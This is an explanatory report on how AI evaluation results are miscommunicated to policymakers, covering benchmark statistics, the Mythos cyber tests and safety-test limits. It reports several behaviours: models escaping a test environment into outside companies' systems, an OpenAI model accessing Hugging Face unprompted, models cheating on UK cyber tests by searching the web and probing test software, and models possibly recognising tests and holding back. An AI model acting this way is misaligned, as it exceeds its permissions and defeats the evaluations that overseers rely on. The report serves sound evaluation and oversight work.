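# The communication gap between AI developers and policymakers over what AI evaluations can show

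## What AI evaluations are and who relies on them

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI system's abilities, behaviour or safeguards. Developers run evaluations while they build a model and again before they release it, and government institutes and outside specialists run their own. Companies and governments base major decisions about releasing models partly on these tests, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) notes that test scores also appear in marketing, procurement guidelines and policy debate.

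Most of the people who make those decisions did not run the tests. A communication gap arises when lawmakers or officials read more or less into a result than the test supports, or when testers produce results that do not answer the question a rule depends on. Many policymakers remain unclear about how evaluations work, according to *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

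### The kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. CSET likens it to a school exam because every model gets the same questions, and the questions stay the same over time. The benchmarks GPQA and WMDP test what chatbots know about subjects such as chemistry and biology.

A capability evaluation measures what a system can do when testers push it to do its best. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a philosophical definition, under which a system has a capability to do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Testers can observe only performance, and a poor performance may mean that the model lacks the ability or that nobody managed to bring it out. Trying to bring it out is called elicitation, which can include careful prompts, extra training, more computing time and software that lets the model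 use tools. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by several large developers, says in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* that testers looking for the upper limit of a harmful ability usually work on the model before its developer has added safety guardrails.

Testers have to measure the most dangerous abilities indirectly. They cannot ethically check whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help, so they can instead check whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen, an example given in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

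A propensity evaluation measures what a system tends to do when it has a choice. As *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) explains, a model may be able to teach someone to make a bioweapon but still refrain from doing so. Estimating the chance of harm requires evidence of both capability and propensity. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, describes the science of gathering both kinds of evidence as still at an early stage.

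A safeguard evaluation measures how well a system's safeguards prevent misuse. The same model can do very well on a test of hazardous biology with its safeguards off and refuse nearly every such question with them on. Both results are correct, but a reader who does not know which version the testers used can draw opposite conclusions from them.

In red-teaming, a team of experts, sometimes with automated help, plays the attacker and looks for weaknesses in the system, changing its approach as it learns. This flexibility makes red-teaming better than a benchmark at finding problems nobody had listed, but also harder to repeat. CSET warns that people now use the term for several different activities, so readers learn little from it unless the testers also describe what they did.

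Uplift studies measure how much a model helps people with a task, compared with the tools they already have. The Frontier Model Forum outlines a design in which one group gets the model, a control group gets only web search, and both attempt steps in a laboratory protocol for making a pathogen. The difference between the groups' results indicates the added risk. The UK's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) set out the same comparison with internet search. Lawmakers often want to know how much help a model adds, but testers have seldom measured it. Weidinger and colleagues cite a December 2023 count in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of how people interact with the system. The results of uplift studies are also hard to interpret. CSET describes one on planning biological attacks in which differences in the participants' expertise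 mattered more to their success than access to a language model.

### Who runs the tests and who uses them

Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google know the most about their own models. They have the training data, the internal test results and, often, models more capable than those the public can use. They publish part of what they know in a "system card" or "model card", a document that describes how they trained and tested a model.

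A third-party evaluator is an outside company, non-profit or government body that tests a developer's AI systems and that the developer does not control. The argument for using one is that somebody without a stake in the result should check a company's claims about its own product. The UK AI Security Institute argues that this independence gives outside tests a legitimacy that internal tests lack.

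That institute, UK AISI, is the British government's testing body. It tests models for abilities in areas such as cyberattack, chemistry and biology, and tries to break their safeguards. Its findings inform policy and the government's regular dealings with AI companies and national security partners, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. UK AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that CAISI has voluntary testing arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Google and Microsoft, and that 11 jurisdictions have an institute of this type. The institutes sometimes work together. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a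 Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*.

Regulators apply existing rules. In the European Union, these include the AI Act and a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Bengio and colleagues list among several recent measures that move developers towards standard ways of testing and reporting. They add that most AI risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law.

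Legislators learn much of what they know about AI tests through their staff. In May 2026, Senator Jim Banks wrote to the Trump administration to ask what expertise the government needs to assess advanced models and when companies should have to hand over evaluation results. He also requested a staff-level briefing within 60 days (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight*, 2026). Outside experts and advocates also brief members, sometimes privately.

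### From a test range to Congress

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, prompted Banks's letter. UK AISI had tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average.

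The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the test conditions along with the score. The testers told the model to attack and gave it network access. The simulation had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off security alerts. The institute concluded from this that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once given network access. It wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

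Some press coverage included the test conditions. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported the three successes in ten attempts and discussed the artificial test environment. A Washington Times piece (2026) urging Congress to act cited unnamed experts who suggested that the model "could collapse America's cybersecurity infrastructure". Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* records sceptics' argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe had followed its launch.

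Members of Congress largely left out the conditions. On 7 May the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, wrote to the Secretary of Homeland Security that the world was coming to grips with "the fact that advanced AI models will rapidly surpass humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws (Senate Democrats, 2026). He was stating a forecast as a fact. Six days later 35 members of the House wrote to the National Cyber Director (Office of Representative Latta, 2026). They cited Anthropic's reports, not the institute's test, and attributed to Anthropic the claim that there were thousands of severe flaws, unknown to the software's makers, in every major operating system and web browser. Their main request was for a plan to handle a flood of newly discovered flaws. The need for that plan does not depend on whether the model can beat an alert defender, so leaving out the conditions did less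 harm than it might have.

The White House was already considering executive action when the House letter arrived, according to Axios' *Lawmakers press White House to act on AI cyber threats* (2026). On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), the order directs the Treasury and two security agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of advanced models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that on 23 July Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who had both signed the House letter, introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose full name includes "Independent Evaluation".

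The link between the evaluation and the policy is loose here, because Schumer and the House members were reacting to Mythos as a whole, mostly through Anthropic's account of it. But the stages are the usual ones: a tester runs an evaluation and writes it up, journalists and advocates repeat the result, staff brief a member, and policymakers base a bill or order on what remains of the original result.

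### How a result changes meaning

The most common error is to treat a model's failure under particular test conditions as proof that it lacks the ability. In a hypothetical case, an engineer tests whether a model can shut down the control system of a water-treatment plant. The model fails in all 50 attempts, and the engineer writes, "We found no evidence that the model can do this under these conditions." An aide limited to one page cuts "under these conditions", and the lawmaker then announces at a hearing that the model cannot do it.

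The engineer's sentence covers 50 attempts with one set of tools, while the lawmaker's covers every attempt anyone will ever make, including those with more computing time or a later version of the model. Researchers do not claim that much for their tests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals for AI treaties, notes that evaluations cannot give total confidence in a model's safety. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low.

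Mythos Preview provided a real example within weeks. In April it could not complete UK AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves the kind of technology that runs industrial equipment. The institute cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck on the part of the simulation involving ordinary office computers. In May the institute tested a newer version, which solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). Its successes on The Last Ones rose from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The April result was still correct for the version tested in April, but it did not establish what Mythos in general could not do.

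People make the opposite mistake when they assume that one alarming event is common. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had got out of a test environment and into outside organisations' systems. The company found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests, CFO Dive reported. The systems belonged to three outside parties, according to *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), published by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, which also mentions an OpenAI model that accessed the AI company Hugging Face without a human telling it to. On 6 August, Representative Ted Lieu said on television that advanced models "are already doing unauthorized hacks of other companies", according to Forkast.

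Lieu was right that the hacks happened, but a listener would not guess that Anthropic's cases came from a search through 141,000 runs. That number also doesn't give the rate to expect in ordinary use, because the runs were tests of hacking skill and the company could count only what its review caught. One such event may be enough to justify a rule, but a lawmaker who mistakes a rare failure for a common one is likely to write a different rule, and perhaps a worse one.

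### The evaluation gap, and what a rule needs from a test

Careful listening would not solve all of this, because the tests themselves are imperfect. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap," in which a system's pre-release test results poorly predict how useful or dangerous it will be in real use. Tests may overstate how useful a system is at work or miss a danger. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

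The evaluation gap is the difference between how an AI system performs on a test and how it behaves in real use. There is also a communication gap between the people who run tests and the people who use the results. Closing one gap would not close the other. An official who understood every condition of a test could still be misled if the test predicted real use poorly, and even an excellent test is of little use to an official who hears only the headline result. Officials often have to act before better evidence arrives.

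Technical people also contribute to the communication gap, because they often do not know what a rule needs from them. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that testers start with the decision their test is meant to inform. In its example, an official must decide whether to allow the release of a model that might enable software developers without security training to attack critical infrastructure. The testers should first establish that this is the decision, then work out how such an attack would proceed, which abilities the model would have to supply, and what level of ability would be dangerous. They need these answers to design a test whose result is relevant to the official's decision.

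The House letter of May 2026 gives an idea of what lawmakers would ask for. Its signatories wanted to know what types of software flaw a model can reliably find or exploit, how much computing each useful finding takes, and how well guardrails prevent misuse. They wanted to use this information to judge whether releasing a model, or widening access to it, would help defenders or attackers more. The number of steps a model completes in a simulated network helps answer only the first of these three questions.

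Part of the difficulty is that policymakers have not decided what a test should establish. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes two proposals. Righetti wants tests that would clearly persuade policymakers and the public that a model is dangerous enough to justify a step such as pausing development. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety, as companies in other high-risk industries do. An inconclusive test would leave the developer free to continue under Righetti's proposal, but may be enough to stop it under Miotti and Wasil's. Engineers cannot choose between these proposals on technical grounds, so they need to know which one the law intends before they design a test.

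## From a benchmark score to a claim about ability

A score of 90% on a science benchmark means that a model's answers matched the answer key on nine questions out of ten, under conditions the testers chose. People who quote the score usually want to make a broader claim, for example that the model reasons like a scientist. But the score depends on which tasks are in the benchmark, what counts as a right answer and how the model was set up for the test. The model's training data may have included the answers, and chance can raise or lower the score a little. The broader claim also requires deciding what ability the tasks measure, which is often the weakest step.

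The science test GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) illustrates most of these problems. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and even experts with PhDs answer only 65% of them correctly, according to *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a brief for policymakers from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Developers who announce a new model usually quote its score on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions.

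### Setting up the test

GPQA Diamond is one of the simplest benchmarks. Each question has four possible answers, and the tester adds only an instruction to the model and a setting for how much its answers may vary. Even so, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, found that four popular software packages for running the test each used a different instruction.

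Setup matters much more when a model has to do something, such as edit files, than when it answers multiple-choice questions. Such tests need a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and takes it through a task step by step. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold alone moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. The interface used to connect to the model can matter too. On tau-bench, a test in which a second model plays the user, the Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one.

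According to Epoch AI, a single standard scaffold makes models easier to compare, but testers who want to know the most a model can do need to use the best available product built around it. A regulator worried about dangerous abilities usually needs to know that upper limit, and a table that ranks models on a common scaffold may understate every model's abilities.

The number of attempts also changes the result. Claude Mythos Preview completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, somebody who can try ten times will succeed at least once about 97% of the time. The 97% figure better fits an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, while the 30% figure fits a defender who needs the tool to work the first time.

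### Small leads and the arithmetic of chance

Even a well-run test has a limited number of questions. Suppose that the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond are a random draw from a large pool of similar ones. For a model that answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 198, the margin is 4.2 percentage points, so a score of 90% is consistent with a true rate from about 86% to 94%. On all 448 questions, the margin would be 2.8 points.

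The difference between two models' scores is less certain than either score, because luck affects both. On GPQA Diamond, a 2-point lead amounts to four questions. If a reader has only the two totals, models scoring near 90% on that benchmark have to differ by about 6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

When two models take the same test, comparing their results question by question can make the comparison more precise. Suppose model A gets 180 of 200 questions right and model B gets 172, a lead of 4 points. If they disagree on only 10 questions, and A is right on 9 of them, the margin of error on the lead shrinks to about 3 points and the lead is probably real. If they disagree on 40 questions, with A right on 24 and B on 16, the lead is still 4 points but the margin is about 6, no better than from comparing totals. Question-by-question comparison therefore helps when the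 models tend to fail on the same questions.

Running the test again only partly reduces the uncertainty in the score, because it adds no new questions. Testers usually run GPQA Diamond between 8 and 32 times and average the results, which evens out variation in the model's answers. In Epoch AI's testing, GPT-5 scored 84.5% with a standard error of 2.2 points, which still gives a margin of error of more than 4 points.

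Epoch checked whether developers exaggerate by comparing these results with the published GPQA Diamond scores for eight leading models, and found no significant difference for any of them. This is some evidence that developers report their scores honestly, but with margins this wide, the check could easily have missed an exaggeration of two or three points.

The formula accounts only for chance in which questions were chosen. It assumes that the answer key is right, that the model had not already seen the questions, and that the questions measure what people say they measure.

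### Leakage and saturation

Developers train models on vast amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks are available. A model trained on a benchmark's questions and answers can score well without being able to solve new questions of the same kind.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear example of this effect from 2023. The researchers Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 problems from Codeforces, a website for programming competitions. GPT-4 regularly solved problems the site classed as easy if they had been added before 5 September 2021, but it solved none of those added later. An average score across old and new problems would have hidden this difference and suggested that GPT-4 was a moderately able programmer. Developers often do not report whether they checked for overlap between test problems and training data. The paper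 cites an October 2024 study that found such reports for only 9 of 30 models.

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high on it that it can no longer show which of them is better, or whether next year's model has improved. GPQA reached this point by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). A model that answers nearly every GPQA question correctly is still good at answering GPQA questions.

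Errors in the answer key matter most when scores are near the top of the scale. Stanford AI Lab cites research that found faults in up to 5% of GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems. If one question in twenty is faulty, the difference between 95% and 99% may have little to do with mathematical ability. Faults can be far more common. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, an advanced benchmark that expert mathematicians had written and vetted.

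### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench Verified had nearly all of these problems. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. In each task, the model gets a report of a real bug in an open-source project and has to fix the code. It passes only if its fix passes a set of automated tests that it never sees. Developers routinely published their models' scores on it when they released new models.

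By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Either models were reaching their limits or the remaining tasks were faulty, or possibly both. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

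Most of the faults were in the scoring rule. In one task, the hidden tests require a function named `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the bug report, so a model can fix the bug and still fail because it gave its function another name. In another task, the bug report describes one problem but the tests check for three, because the original fix covered all three.

The audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 tasks (about 16%) were faulty. A model that failed those tasks and solved the rest would score just under 84%, so the leading models, at about 81%, had almost no room left to improve without passing faulty tasks.

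Models could still raise their scores by remembering material from their training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a setting that the bug report did not call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original human repair or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same.

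Its recommended replacement, SWE-bench Pro, lasted only a few months. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some faults again made the test too hard, but others made it too easy, because the hidden tests checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

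OpenAI did not name a second replacement, but it called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, published one in October. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that more than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task. They graded each change on whether the project could accept it as it stood, including whether it met unstated requirements that a competent programmer would infer. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% on the previous version to 45.5%, and Kimi K3's fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The gap between them grew from about 10 points to about 28 because the tasks and the grading had changed, not because either model had become worse at programming. "Ten points behind" therefore means little unless the speaker names the test and the version. Cognition's commercial interest is also a reason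 to want others to check its benchmark.

Outside groups have started to check benchmarks. Epoch AI now labels *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark, although it had previously estimated an error rate of only 5 to 10%. In *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) announced a wider Epoch project in October to audit benchmark quality.

### What the tasks stand for

A benchmark can measure the wrong thing even if its answer key is correct and none of its questions leaked into the training data. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A "construct" is an ability or quality, such as reasoning or medical skill, that testers can't observe directly and have to infer from performance on tasks.

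Eriksson and colleagues describe a model that identified collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. The model relied on chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition, because most of the X-rays of collapsed lungs showed one. When researchers removed the images with drains from the training data, performance fell by more than 20%. The original accuracy figure was correct, but a hospital would want such a model for undiagnosed patients, who do not have chest drains.

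Professional exams raise a similar doubt. A bar exam tests legal knowledge in a form that language models handle especially well, and Narayanan and Kapoor object that lawyers don't spend all day answering such questions. An exam can be a reasonable test for people because a person who passes usually has other skills the exam does not cover, but testers can't assume that a model that passes has those skills too.

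Salaudeen and colleagues offer policymakers three questions for catching this kind of mistake: what exactly is the claim, what was tested, and does the test support the claim?

Understanding a claim about a model requires separating what testers can measure directly from what they have to infer. A good set of sums can settle whether a model does arithmetic accurately. Intelligence is a construct, which testers have to infer, so the claim that a model is intelligent needs much more evidence, including an argument that the tasks represent intelligence.

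In GPQA, a model chooses among listed answers to difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The benchmark does not require the model to design an experiment, and it does not cover medicine or engineering.

Whether the test supports the claim depends on which claim a company makes. Salaudeen and colleagues consider three that people have based on high GPQA scores:

- *The model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.* GPQA mostly supports this. Experts selected the questions, and the results carry over reasonably well to other graduate-level tests.
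- *The model can accurately answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences.* This needs more evidence. GPQA covers three sciences, and its multiple-choice format may miss deeper analysis. Questions from other fields, and questions that the model has to answer in its own words, would help.
- *The model has general reasoning ability at graduate level.* GPQA largely fails to support this. A developer would have to show, among other things, that GPQA scores track results on established tests of reasoning and on reasoning outside science, such as logic puzzles or philosophy.

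The researchers describe their gradings as subjective. They based them on five kinds of validity: whether the test covers all the relevant cases (content validity), whether its results agree with an accepted standard (criterion validity), whether it measures what it is meant to measure (construct validity), whether the results carry over to other settings (external validity), and what happens when people act on them (consequential validity). A legislative aide with ten minutes will get most of the benefit from the three plain questions. The five kinds are more useful to someone drafting a testing requirement, who can use them to decide what evidence to ask a developer for.

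A high GPQA score alone cannot establish that a model reasons at graduate level in many fields, though the model may well do so. Anyone who denies that the model has this ability needs evidence too, because a score that fails to support a claim does not refute it.

### Overrating and underrating models

Benchmark scores can overstate how useful a model is at work. The non-profit evaluator METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, to review 296 repairs that five AI models had written for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The newest of these models was released in 2025. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that had passed the automatic tests, because they were badly written, broke other parts of the program, or did not fix the reported bug.

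Human reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also mixed in human-written repairs that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 points below the automatic score, so a 60% benchmark score does not mean that a model will resolve 60% of the bugs in a real project.

METR gave each model one try and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work after a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and it does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable repairs. Its result is about what one can infer from a score. Citing it as proof that AI programmers are half as good as advertised would be the same kind of mistake as taking the original score at face value.

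Scores can also understate a model's ability. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and limits on text use for SWE-bench Verified, then retested key models. The same models scored significantly higher, so the earlier scores had understated their ability because of weak elicitation. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that corrections to FrontierMath also raised scores across the board while leaving the rankings broadly intact. Mistakes in the test had apparently lowered the models' scores.

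Relying on an old result has the same effect. An official who learned that the best model solved 23% of SWE-bench Pro, and repeated the figure eight months later, would have been wrong because the best score was by then 80%. Broken tasks make both figures unreliable, but they cannot account for most of the change. METR's finding needs the same care now that newer models have replaced the ones it studied.

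In policy, underrating a model can be more dangerous than overrating it. An inflated coding score may lead an agency to buy a disappointing tool, but a misleadingly low score on a test of hacking ability may lead it to take no action against a real threat. The agency may not learn of the mistake until somebody uses the model in an attack.

### What law can still take from imperfect tests

Legislators have already begun to rely on benchmarks. Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre but write in a personal capacity, list several examples from the EU's AI Act in their review. The Act gives benchmarks a role in showing that high-risk systems are accurate, robust and secure, and in deciding which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", a category that brings extra duties. They also expect benchmarks to matter for audits under the EU's Digital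 Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act.

The review drew on about 100 studies published between 2014 and 2024, more than half of them from 2023 or later, and sorted the faults in benchmarking under nine headings. Many concern how people make benchmarks. One study found that only four of 24 leading language-model benchmarks came with the scripts needed to repeat the results. Others concern incentives, since companies use high scores in marketing and have little reason to publicise a test's weaknesses. The review also covers the choice of what to test. A comparison of existing benchmarks with what doctors and nurses said they needed from AI found none for the clinical tasks they most urgently wanted help with.

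Scores on many popular "safety" benchmarks rise with a model's general ability. A company can therefore release a more capable model and report a better safety score without getting any closer to solving the problems the benchmark is named for. Critics call this "safetywashing". A safety rule that required a minimum score on such a benchmark could reward capability while its drafters believed they were rewarding safety.

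Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* accepts nearly every criticism of benchmarks but rejects the conclusion that legislators should ignore them. Officials will make decisions about AI whether or not they have good tests, he argues, and the usual alternative to imperfect evidence is no evidence. He criticizes two groups equally for disregarding evidence that evaluations already provide. One group predicted that AI would not match humans at particular tasks, turned out to be wrong, and kept looking for reasons to dismiss the progress. The other predicted superhuman general AI by now and insists that current models prove it right.

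SWE-bench Verified partly supports his view. OpenAI says the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress after its release and became misleading later, as models improved and were trained on its contents. Throwing out every score from 2024 because the benchmark had become misleading by 2026 would discard useful information.

Manheim writes that even bad evaluations are informative, especially when the people who receive the results understand what the testers evaluated. They need to know who did what and how, whether the test is a valid measure, and what they should do differently because of the result. Without that knowledge, a number can be worse than nothing, because it makes a guess look like a measurement.

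Researchers have proposed modest ways to meet the condition. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every published ranking of coding models include the results of an audit, a list of the unstated requirements in the tests, a check for leakage and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. Salaudeen and colleagues would require developers to state which claims their evaluations support, and explain why the evaluations are valid evidence for those claims, before anyone uses their AI systems in a critical field such as healthcare.

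## Why passing a safety test does not prove a model safe

Tests cannot easily support a developer's claim that a model is safe. One success can prove that a model is able to do something, but a failure proves only that the model did not do it with the tools, time and instructions the testers gave it. Test results therefore set a lower bound on ability, and the model may be able to do a good deal more than it did in the test.

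A model that fails at a dangerous task in a safety test may lack the skill, but it may also have run out of computing time, struggled with clumsy software tools, or recognised the test and held back. The score is the same in every case, so it can't show whether the model lacks the skill, which is the only reassuring explanation.

Successes need checking too, because models sometimes cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI gave each of five models 475 runs of its cyber tests. All five took shortcuts that the rules did not allow, at rates from 7.8% of runs (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4). Some searched the web for answers or probed the software that ran the test. A model that looks up an answer has not demonstrated the skill being tested. Once testers have ruled out cheating, though, one success proves that the model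 can do the task, while no number of failures can prove that it can't.

### More computing time, better results

How close a test comes to a model's real limit depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the model's full ability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) demonstrates this by varying how many tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) a model could use before the test stopped. It reports the results as a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes successfully 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need for the task.

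Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the leading models' estimated time horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. If a regulator had set a danger threshold at a full working day, these models would have passed at the lower limit and failed at the higher one.

Longer tasks take more tokens. A task that takes a person a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most for safety. No model completed The Last Ones, the institute's simulated 32-step network attack, until it could use at least 30 million tokens. About 8% of the institute's smaller cyber tasks were solved only with a limit of 10 million or more.

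Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a low token limit also makes progress look slower. AISI had earlier estimated, using the 2.5-million limit, that the time horizon of leading models doubled every 4.7 months. With 50 million tokens, the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper. AISI reports that Irregular, an outside group that tests models, limited turns instead of tokens and also found larger gains in newer models.

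Extra computing does not improve results on every test. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual limit. The institute thinks that more tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written. If results stop rising as testers add resources, that is some evidence that the model is close to the best it can do. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a time limit or a cap on the number of turns can also stop results from rising.

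When the AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model's results were still improving when the test ended at 100 million tokens. The institute said it expected further gains with more tokens, so the published score is best read as a minimum. The price of tokens also keeps falling, so an attack that costs too much for most criminals today may be cheap in a year, even if nobody improves the model.

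### What zero failures can mean

Elicitation matters when officials ask what a model can do. They also ask how often it will do something harmful, and even a perfect test record can be weak evidence about that.

Suppose that a model fails at random in a share *p* of its uses. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

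(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model completes 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A model with a 0.3% failure rate would still pass a 1,000-trial test about one time in 20. If people used that model 10 million times a day, it would fail about 30,000 times a day.

| Trials with no failures | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures a day at 10 million uses |
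|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. Whether the limit is low enough depends on the harm, since a company could tolerate 30,000 clumsy answers a day but not 30,000 that give useful help in making a weapon.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than a thousand different questions. People who want to misuse a model can also keep trying, so the model may fail far more often for them than in ordinary use. Testers can learn more about the worst cases by deliberately searching for failures, but their results then no longer estimate the failure rate for ordinary users.

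### Crash tests and drug trials

Other industries use tests to assess products that nobody can prove safe in every circumstance. Crash tests put every car through the same few collisions so that buyers can compare the results, but a sensible regulator would not conclude from them that a car is safe in every accident. Evaluators can likewise test AI models under standard conditions without treating a pass as proof of safety in every situation.

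Engineers understand steel and momentum well enough to estimate what will happen to a car in a crash at a speed between two they have tested. AI testers have no comparable theory for predicting, from a model's answers to two requests, how it will answer a third that seems to lie between them.

Drug trials are a useful comparison for AI safety tests. They compare patients who take a drug with a control group, much as uplift studies compare people who use a model with people who don't. Drug regulators know that trials can miss rare side effects. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has about a three-in-four chance of seeing no case of it. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve a drug, and AI regulators could do the same for models.

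A drug's formula stays the same after approval, but a developer can update a model overnight and a customer can connect it to new tools. Each change makes the old test results a less reliable guide. Unlike a pill, a model can also behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars did the same, and in 2015 the company admitted that their software detected emissions tests and cut pollution while the tests ran. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

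### Models that recognise a test

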